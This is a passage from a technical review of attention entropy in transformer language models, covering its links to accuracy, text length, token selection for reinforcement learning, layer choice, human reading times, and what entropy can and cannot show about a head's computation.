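They tested this on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 trivia questions with their correct answers. Between checkpoints, head entropy fell further on the 10% of examples whose correct answers gained the most probability than on the middle 80%. The texts were identical at every checkpoint, so length can't explain the difference. But the reported change is only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the examples whose answers became less likely showed no matching rise in entropy.

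### Later steps and harder questions

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied tasks that require a model to track an exact state, such as the order of a row of items after many swaps. In five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, higher attention entropy went with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was −0.74 in the last quarter of the layers and −0.42 in the early layers.

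Guo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy and accuracy both depend on the number of steps. This alone could produce a strong correlation between them. If entropy correlates at 0.85 with the number of steps and accuracy at −0.85, we would expect a correlation of about −0.72 between entropy and accuracy without any direct link.

The stronger correlation in late layers has been taken as indirect evidence that more than text length is involved. But layers can also differ in how their entropy responds to length. A head that attends to the whole text will spread its attention more widely as the text grows, while a head that attends only to neighbouring tokens won't.

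Attention entropy rose by at least 0.023 bits per step in all five models. Guo and colleagues argue that, beyond a length of 50, this is more than the automatic growth from a longer context. However, if every step adds the same amount of text and the prompt is short, the maximum entropy grows by about 1.44/d bits at step d. This growth is 0.072 bits at step 20 and falls to 0.023 at about step 63. The shortest solutions to their main puzzles take at most 60 steps, so length could account for the rise over most of that range.

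In their own model of how errors accumulate, the measured rise in entropy accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors per step. The rest would have to come from a decline in attention to the tokens that matter, which they didn't measure separately.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured the difficulty of whole questions by counting how many of 14 models solved each one. The questions came from four benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. In six models, the average attention entropy on a question had a correlation of −0.41 to −0.48 with the number of models that solved it, so attention tended to be broader on harder questions.

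This accounts for 17% to 23% of the variation in difficulty. Usama and Chang propose that hard problems make attention diffuse, which makes different models' internal vectors more alike. The correlation could also come from the choice of problems, because benchmarks can differ in both length and difficulty. Repeating the analysis within each benchmark, among problems of similar length, would separate the two explanations.

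### How much of the link comes from length

Adeseye and colleagues compared the first and last fifths of the answers that four small models gave to TruthfulQA questions. Attention entropy rose from the first fifth to the last in all four models, while the uncertainty of their next-token predictions rose in two and fell in two. The table also includes an estimate of how much ln n, the maximum attention entropy, grew between the midpoints of those fifths, based on average prompt and answer lengths. All figures are changes in nats.

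| Model | Maximum attention entropy | Attention entropy | Next-token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.83 | +0.72 | +0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.51 | +0.67 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +1.46 | +0.57 | +0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.75 | +0.28 | −0.53 |

In every model, attention entropy rose by 38% to 44% of the rise in its maximum possible value, which depends on sequence length. The models also rank in the same order by both increases. Length could therefore explain most of the rise in entropy, whether a model was becoming more or less certain.

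*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* finds little connection between attention entropy and next-token uncertainty, even after dividing attention entropy by ln n. The correlation after this normalisation was −0.19 over 97,995 tokens, so tokens with broader attention were, if anything, slightly more predictable.

None of the studies that link entropy to correct answers, reasoning steps or question difficulty reports dividing it by ln n. Studies of token selection, layer choice and reading times control for length better, by normalising entropy, comparing layers at the same token, or matching the number of tokens in the inputs.

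### Selecting tokens for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model usually gets one reward for a whole response, and every token contributes equally to the update. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tests whether some tokens are more useful than others. It ranks tokens within each response by normalised entropy, so that long responses don't dominate the high-entropy group.

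The table gives the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks after different kinds of training. The methods in the last four rows use all the tokens but give some of them more weight.

| Tokens used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| All, equally | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 33.70 |
| Lowest-entropy 20% | 31.72 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 22.10 |
| All, more weight on low entropy | 34.25 |
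| All, more weight on high entropy | 35.76 |
| All, weight shifting from low to high entropy | 37.15 |
| All, weight shifting from high to low entropy | 36.85 |

Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but worked less well than training on randomly chosen tokens. Five of the eight runs on high-entropy tokens collapsed, with very short answers, unstable lengths or degenerate reasoning. The other three averaged 35.80, better than training on all tokens. That average exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out the runs that collapsed.

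Position in the response doesn't seem to explain these differences, because training only on early or only on late tokens gave different results. Next-token uncertainty doesn't explain them either, because training only on the tokens with the most uncertain predictions averaged 34.35, about the same as training on all tokens.

The weighting results are less clear. Shifting weight over time from low-entropy to high-entropy tokens helped, and shifting it the other way helped by a similar amount. Starting with low-entropy tokens was much better on the AIME competition problems (9.75 against 3.78) but worse on the average of the other three benchmarks (46.28 against 47.87). A schedule that shifted weight between random groups of tokens would show whether the gain depends on entropy.

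### Choosing a layer by its entropy

Sakai and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the earlier layer in contrastive decoding: take the layer with the highest attention entropy, or the one with the lowest. All the layers can attend to the same text at a given token, so text length can't favour either rule. The existing method chooses the layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. The table gives scores in percent on a version of TruthfulQA with several correct options per question.

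| Model | Ordinary decoding | Existing method | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.7 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 47.1 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 47.5 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.3 |

In five of the six models, the opposite rules scored within 0.6 points of each other, and both did far better than ordinary decoding. Most of the gain must therefore come from contrasting the last layer with an earlier layer, regardless of the earlier layer's entropy.

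LLaMA-7B is the exception, with a gap of 7.4 points in favour of low entropy. The low-entropy rule mostly chose layers 22 to 30 in this model, while the existing method chose layer 16 more than 80% of the time. The advantage could come from using deeper layers. Always choosing one fixed deep layer would test this.

The gains also depend on the task. When LLaMA-65B had to pick the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, ordinary decoding scored 72.1%, and the two entropy rules scored 70.8% and 71.1%.

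### Predicting human reading times

Psycholinguists use attention entropy to predict how long people take to read each word. The idea comes from a theory that a reader who reaches a verb, for example, has to retrieve its subject from memory, and that this takes longer if several earlier words fit. Broad attention in a transformer could reflect the same competition between words.

Ryu and Lewis proposed this link in 2021. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) reports that Ryu and Lewis's attention entropy showed patterns consistent with the interference that occurs when people process subject-verb agreement. But *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) notes that the result relied on a single head that specialises in subjects. A version that combined heads predicted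 ordinary reading only weakly once the analysis included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is.

Oh and Schuler therefore left out each token's attention to itself, rescaled the other weights and divided the entropy by its maximum. Without these changes, their statistical models did not converge properly. They used the top layer of GPT-2 small, and their analysis accounted for word length, word frequency, position in the sentence and GPT-2's surprisal.

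Oh and Schuler found that entropy and related attention measures improved predictions of people's reading times beyond what surprisal and other factors could explain. They used one dataset in which 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word, and another in which an eye tracker recorded ten people reading newspaper editorials. Measures of how far attention shifts from one word to the next generally improved predictions more than entropy did. In the key-press data, an increase of one standard deviation in such a measure was associated with up to 6.59 milliseconds more reading time per word, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. In the eye-tracking data, the increase was up to 1.05 milliseconds, compared with 3.81 for surprisal.

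GPT-2 small, from 2019, remains the standard choice in this field because larger models predict reading times less well, according to Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026) in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*. Later work has instead changed what the model attends to. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) compares an ordinary transformer with one that also builds the grammatical structure of the sentence. Adding normalised entropy improved the log-likelihood of the predicted reading times by 35.2 for the ordinary model and 96.3 for the grammatical one. The larger gain for the grammatical model suggests that readers retrieve phrases as well as single words.

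In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built different memory limits into transformers' attention. Limits that depend on the content of the intervening words fit reading times best. This is consistent with the idea that competing words, as well as distance, slow retrieval.

Dotlačil and Takmaz ran a more controlled test with 24 pairs of sentences. People read "called" more slowly in "the firemen that the residents called" than in "the firemen that called the residents". The researchers added words at the start of some sentences so that both versions had the same number of tokens before the verb.

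One study used a transformer that applies the same block six times and assigns each token an "energy", which should be high when the token is hard to fit into its context. Surprisal at the verb was nearly the same in both versions of the sentences. In the fifth pass, attention entropy (t = 12.8) and energy (t = 15.3) were both much higher in the version that people read more slowly. Length can't explain these differences. But attention entropy doesn't capture every difficulty, because people also slow down at "the residents" in the slower version, which surprisal predicts and attention entropy doesn't.

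The formula for energy suggests why entropy might predict difficulty. For a head with scores sᵢ and weights pᵢ,

ln[exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)] = (p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ) + H

The attention part of the energy is the negative of this sum, so higher entropy by itself lowers the energy. Since the energy was higher in the harder sentences, other terms must have outweighed this effect. The average score may be one of them, since it is low when no earlier word matches the query well. Dotlačil and Takmaz note that poor matches and broad attention tend to occur together, so entropy may predict slow reading partly because it indicates a poor match.

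## What entropy can show about the computation

Researchers often go from observing that a head is focused to claiming that it selects relevant information. Low entropy supports only part of that claim. It guarantees that one or a few tokens dominate the head's weighted average, but it doesn't show that the head attends to them because of their content, or that the model uses the result. The inference needs four premises:

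- The attention weights determine what the head mixes.
- Entropy is an adequate summary of those weights.
- The head's focus depends on the content of the input.
- Later parts of the network use the mixture.

### Different weights can give the same output

A head's weights and value vectors together determine its output, but many sets of weights can give the same output when a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*.

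The output is a weighted sum of n value vectors with d entries each. A change to the weights leaves the output the same if it satisfies d linear equations, one for each entry. One more equation keeps the sum of the weights at one. The weights can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. That is 63 directions for BERT (d = 64) on a text of 128 tokens, and 8,063 for Llama-3.1-8B (d = 128) on a text of 8,192 tokens.

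The weights also have to stay non-negative, which limits how much they can change. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to zero and can hardly decrease, so there may be no other solution.

We can therefore infer less about a head's output from high entropy than from low entropy. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with d entries is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. If a Llama head with 128-entry value vectors spreads its weight evenly over 8,192 tokens, its entropy is 9.01 nats. Some set of weights on at most 129 of those tokens, with an entropy of at most 4.86 nats, would give the same output. Low entropy is usually less ambiguous, except when a head attends to a sink. The head's output is then near zero, and a head with broad attention can produce the same output if its value vectors cancel out.

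*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a head produces its attention weights. A head computes them from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. This objection does limit the proof, but a difference in entropy between two heads still doesn't prove that their outputs differ.

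Brunner and colleagues removed the part of BERT's attention weights that has no effect on the output. The peak in attention to separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared, which supports the idea that this attention does nothing. The remaining weights, which they call effective attention, can be negative, so the entropy formula doesn't apply to them.

### Vectors that already contain other words

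Attention weights apply to vectors, and after the first layer each vector already contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly each vector responds to a small change in each input token, then divided by the total over all input tokens. A token's median share of its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of vectors responded more to some other token than to their own.

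If a head in layer 7 puts all its weight on one token of a 58-token input, its attention entropy is zero, but that token typically accounts for only 14.4% of the vector the head copies. If the rest came equally from the other 57 tokens, the entropy of the tokens' contributions would be 3.87 nats, equivalent to 48 effective tokens. The actual entropy is lower because nearby tokens contribute more than distant ones.

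Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of tokens from their last-layer vectors, using a learned linear transformation and a search for the most similar token in the same input. It is therefore usually right to associate a vector with its word, but a head attending to that vector may also get information about other words.

This problem doesn't arise in the first layer, where each vector contains only its own token and position. Many of the broad heads in BERT and GPT-2 are in the lowest layers, so their entropy describes a mixture of words more directly than the entropy of a focused head near the output.

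### Equal entropy with unequal effects

Entropy is an incomplete summary of attention because it ignores which tokens receive the weight. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) provides an unusually clean test of how much this matters, because most of the encoder's attention weights were set by hand. Seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer had a fixed pattern. One of these put all its weight on the current token, another on the previous token and a third on the next.

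Two other patterns covered the earlier and later context, leaving out the current token and its neighbours. Their weights grew with the cube of the position, so tokens closer to the current one got more weight. Over m tokens, such a pattern has an entropy of about ln m − 0.64, which corresponds to roughly 0.53m effective tokens. The last two patterns covered the whole sentence.

After training, Raganato and colleagues masked one pattern at a time in all six encoder layers. The table shows the change in BLEU.

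| Masked pattern | Entropy | English-German | German-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Previous token | 0 | −3.05 | −3.26 |
| Next token | 0 | −2.08 | −1.36 |
| Earlier context | About ln m − 0.64 | −1.42 | −2.85 |
| Later context | About ln m − 0.64 | −0.47 | −0.66 |

The three single-token patterns have the same entropy, but masking one makes almost no difference and masking another lowers the score by more than 3 BLEU. The current-token head probably adds little because each layer already passes on the token's own vector. The two context patterns are mirror images with the same average entropy, but losing the earlier context does at least three times as much damage as losing the later context.

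### Replacing learned weights with fixed ones

A head can be focused without responding to content, as the previous-token head in GPT-2 is. To find out how much a model needs content-dependent attention, researchers replace its attention weights with weights that are the same for every input. The value vectors still vary with the input, so the head still mixes information from the text.

In Raganato and colleagues' English-German experiment, the model scored 25.02 BLEU with only learned heads, 24.63 with seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer fixed, and 24.64 with all eight fixed. For Vietnamese-English, with only 133,000 training sentences, fixing seven heads raised the score from 26.15 to 29.16. An encoder can therefore do well with focused heads whose attention doesn't depend on content. But the decoder's attention, including its cross-attention to the source sentence, was still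 learned, so it could select by content. The encoder patterns were also fixed from the start of training, so these results don't show whether an ordinary model relies on content.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa need attention weights that depend on the input. They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used the average for every input. They kept the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its vectors for each of six tasks. Replacing every head's weights this way lowered scores by a relative 8% on average, while replacing half usually caused little or no loss.

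The table compares several replacements in RoBERTa-base. Scores have a maximum of 1, and a model that guesses would score 0 on grammar.

| Attention weights | Sentiment | Inference | Names | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Average over texts | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| All on the current token | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| All zero | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

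Putting all the weight on the current token gives every head an entropy of zero, but works no better than removing the heads. Using each head's average weights across sentences recovers most of the loss on finding names, but less than half of it on inference. This makes sense if some focused heads are positional and others respond to content. Averaging leaves a previous-token head unchanged, but it makes a head that attends to a verb's object broad, because the object's position varies between sentences.

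These models use content more than the small average drop suggests. The new classifier can partly compensate for the replacement, and the models with the best original scores lost the most. The replacement also did more harm to predicting hidden words, the task the models were trained on, raising log perplexity by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models being specialised in that task rather than to a greater need for attention. They cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44, but ELECTRA was also much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with.

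Broad heads seem the most natural candidates for fixed weights. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that attention is equivalent to one step of retrieval from an associative memory. If one key is well separated from the rest, a matching query retrieves a single stored vector. If several keys are similar, the result is close to their average, and if no key stands out, it is close to the average of everything stored. The paper found mostly global averaging in the first layers of transformers and averaging over subsets in higher layers. It proposed replacing the global averaging heads with averages whose weights don't depend on the input.

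### Fixed weights in models from 2025 and 2026

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tested a similar idea in decoders. Halfway through training, they chose the heads whose attention weights varied least between texts, fixed those weights at approximately their average, and continued training. With 25% of heads fixed, perplexity rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with 1 billion. With 50% fixed, it rose by 2.49% and 2.03%.

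Much of this success depends on continuing to train the model after the heads are fixed. Fixing 25% of the heads at the end of training instead raised perplexity by 8.17%. But fixing 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, without further training lowered its average score on five tasks by only 0.37 percentage points.

The chosen heads had higher average normalised entropy than other heads in the same layers (0.837 compared with 0.678) and put less of their weight on the latest 64 tokens (19.0% compared with 40.7%). So in these decoders, many heads that don't need content-dependent weights attend broadly and far back.

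This doesn't prove that broad heads ignore content, because the selection score favours broad heads. The score is the variance of the weights, which depends on squared differences. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens chosen by content, its variance is only about a hundredth that of a head that picks one token by content. Still, variance predicted how much fixing a single head immediately hurt performance, even after Li and colleagues controlled for layer and entropy (partial correlation 0.543). So whether a head can do without content-dependent weights depends on more than its breadth.

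They also tried a selection score based on entropy. For each query position, it subtracts the average entropy over texts from the entropy of the average weights:

Content dependence = H(average weights) − average H

Like Vig and Belinkov's variability score, the result is zero for any head whose weights never change, whether its attention is focused or broad. The result is 2.30 nats for a head that attends to one of ten positions depending on content, and to each equally often.

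Choosing heads by this score gave worse results than choosing them by variance. With 25% of heads fixed in the smaller model, perplexity rose by 1.07% instead of 0.67%. One possible reason is that this score separates broad heads from focused ones much less than variance does. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a head that attends to 100 tokens based on their content scores 3.7 nats, and a head that attends to one scores 8.3. The difference could matter because a model may adapt more easily when a broad head stops responding to content than when a focused one does.

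Some content-dependent attention is nevertheless essential. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models with 500 million parameters that computed queries and keys from different sources. They changed every layer in some models and only every second layer in others. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and percent accuracy on LAMBADA.

| Source of queries and keys | Perplexity, every layer | LAMBADA, every layer | Perplexity, alternate layers | LAMBADA, alternate layers |
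|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current vectors (standard) | 38.1 | 22.9 | – | – |
| Random vectors, same for all inputs | 84.8 | 1.3 | 39.3 | 22.0 |
| One text, same for all inputs | 79.1 | 1.4 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Input words without their context | 79.9 | 3.3 | 38.7 | 23.8 |

The models lost almost all ability to predict the last word of a passage when every layer used fixed attention weights, but kept most of it when half the layers used ordinary attention. This agrees with the results for BERT and the newer decoders, where fixing some of the heads reduces performance only slightly.

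In the models in the last row, the weights responded to the input words, but the queries and keys contained no context. When every layer worked this way, the models did hardly better than with fixed weights. This suggests that selection by content is useful because of the same mixing that makes a focused head hard to interpret.

### Whether the model uses the mixture

Researchers usually mask a head to test whether later parts of a network use its output, and focused heads are often removable. Comparing the effect of masking a head with that of fixing its attention weights shows whether the model depends on how the head selects tokens or just on its output. When Li and colleagues fixed the weights of half the heads, perplexity rose by 2.50%. When they removed those heads instead, it rose by 3.03%, so the heads still contributed a little with fixed weights.

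The difference was larger on a retrieval task. Li and colleagues either fixed the attention weights of a quarter of the heads or removed those heads, then trained the models to recall 8 pairs of keys and values and tested them on 64 pairs. Accuracy was 54.4% with fixed weights, 29.0% with the heads removed and 26.2% with ordinary attention. A head can help with retrieval even if its attention weights don't depend on content, perhaps because it prepares vectors that other heads then search. Fixing the heads of a model that had already learned the task gave no consistent advantage, so the result depends on how the models learned it.

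Blocking attention to part of a prompt tests more than a single head. Nishat and colleagues divided prompts for grid puzzles into instructions, worked examples and the test grid, then blocked attention to one part in five consecutive layers at a time. In T5Gemma, blocking cross-attention to the examples made the correct answer less likely through roughly layers 3 to 17. They note that a model can attend broadly and still clearly depend on the examples.

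That conclusion is reasonable in general, but their two measurements cover different parts of the prompt. They calculated cross-attention entropy only over the test grid, after rescaling the weights there to sum to one, so the result doesn't measure how the model attends to the examples. They also ran the blocking test on a single selected prompt. A better comparison would measure the entropy of attention to the examples on many prompts and block that same attention.

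### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using recurrent models with a single layer of attention. According to Brunner and colleagues, Jain and Wallace showed in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. The learned weights also correlated only weakly to moderately with gradient-based measures of importance. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter also found such alternative weights easily, but these did worse than the learned weights on a simple diagnostic task.

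Jain and Wallace's result limits what low entropy can explain, because if broad weights would lead to the same prediction as focused ones, the prediction didn't depend on the focus. Wiegreffe and Pinter's result suggests the learned weights contain information that alternative weights lack, so the entropy of the learned weights may be informative too. But even if attention weights explain a prediction, their entropy alone explains much less.

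In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation matches what people expect, while a faithful one correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model. For example, a head's focus on the word "dreadful" is a plausible explanation for why a model classifies a film review as negative. To show that this explanation is faithful, researchers would have to change the head's attention or remove its output and see whether the classification changes.

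### What entropy does establish

The entropy H of an attention distribution limits its weights. The largest weight is at least exp(−H), so one token must have a large share when entropy is low. High entropy puts an upper limit on the largest weight, and many tokens must then share most of the total. The table gives these limits for a query that can attend to 128 tokens.

| Entropy (nats) | Largest weight is at least | Largest weight is at most | Fewest tokens that can hold 90% |
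|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 36 |

At both ends of the range, entropy also limits the head's output. Let D be the greatest distance between any two of the value vectors. The output is then within

(1 − exp(−H)) D

of the value vector with the largest weight. At 0.1 nats, this distance is at most 0.10D, so the head practically copies one vector. For a broad head, an inequality due to Pinsker shows that the output is within

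D √((ln n − H) / 2)

of the plain average of the value vectors. At 4.80 nats over 128 tokens, this distance is at most 0.16D, so replacing the head's weights with equal ones would change its output little. At 3 nats the limit is 0.96D, which rules out almost nothing. In the middle of the range, researchers have to look at the weights and the value vectors themselves.

The heads that Li and colleagues chose to fix have an average normalised entropy of 0.837, which is also too low for a useful guarantee. At that entropy, the limit for a query that can attend to 4,096 tokens is 0.82D. Their results show that fixed weights can work well for such heads, but no one could have predicted this from entropy alone.

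Entropy is also a cheap way to choose heads for causal tests. Masking every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 runs per task, while a single pass over a few dozen texts gives the entropy of all the heads. If researchers also calculate the entropy of each head's average weights, they can choose a suitable test for each group:

- If both entropies are near zero, the head attends to a fixed position or a fixed sink. Masking it shows whether the model needs its output.
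- If average entropy is near zero but the average weights have high entropy, the target changes with the input. Fixing the weights at their average tests whether that matters. The target may still be irrelevant, for example a separator whose position changes with sentence length.
- If both entropies are near the maximum, the head averages most of the text. Giving every token equal weight should change little, and masking the head shows whether the model needs that average.
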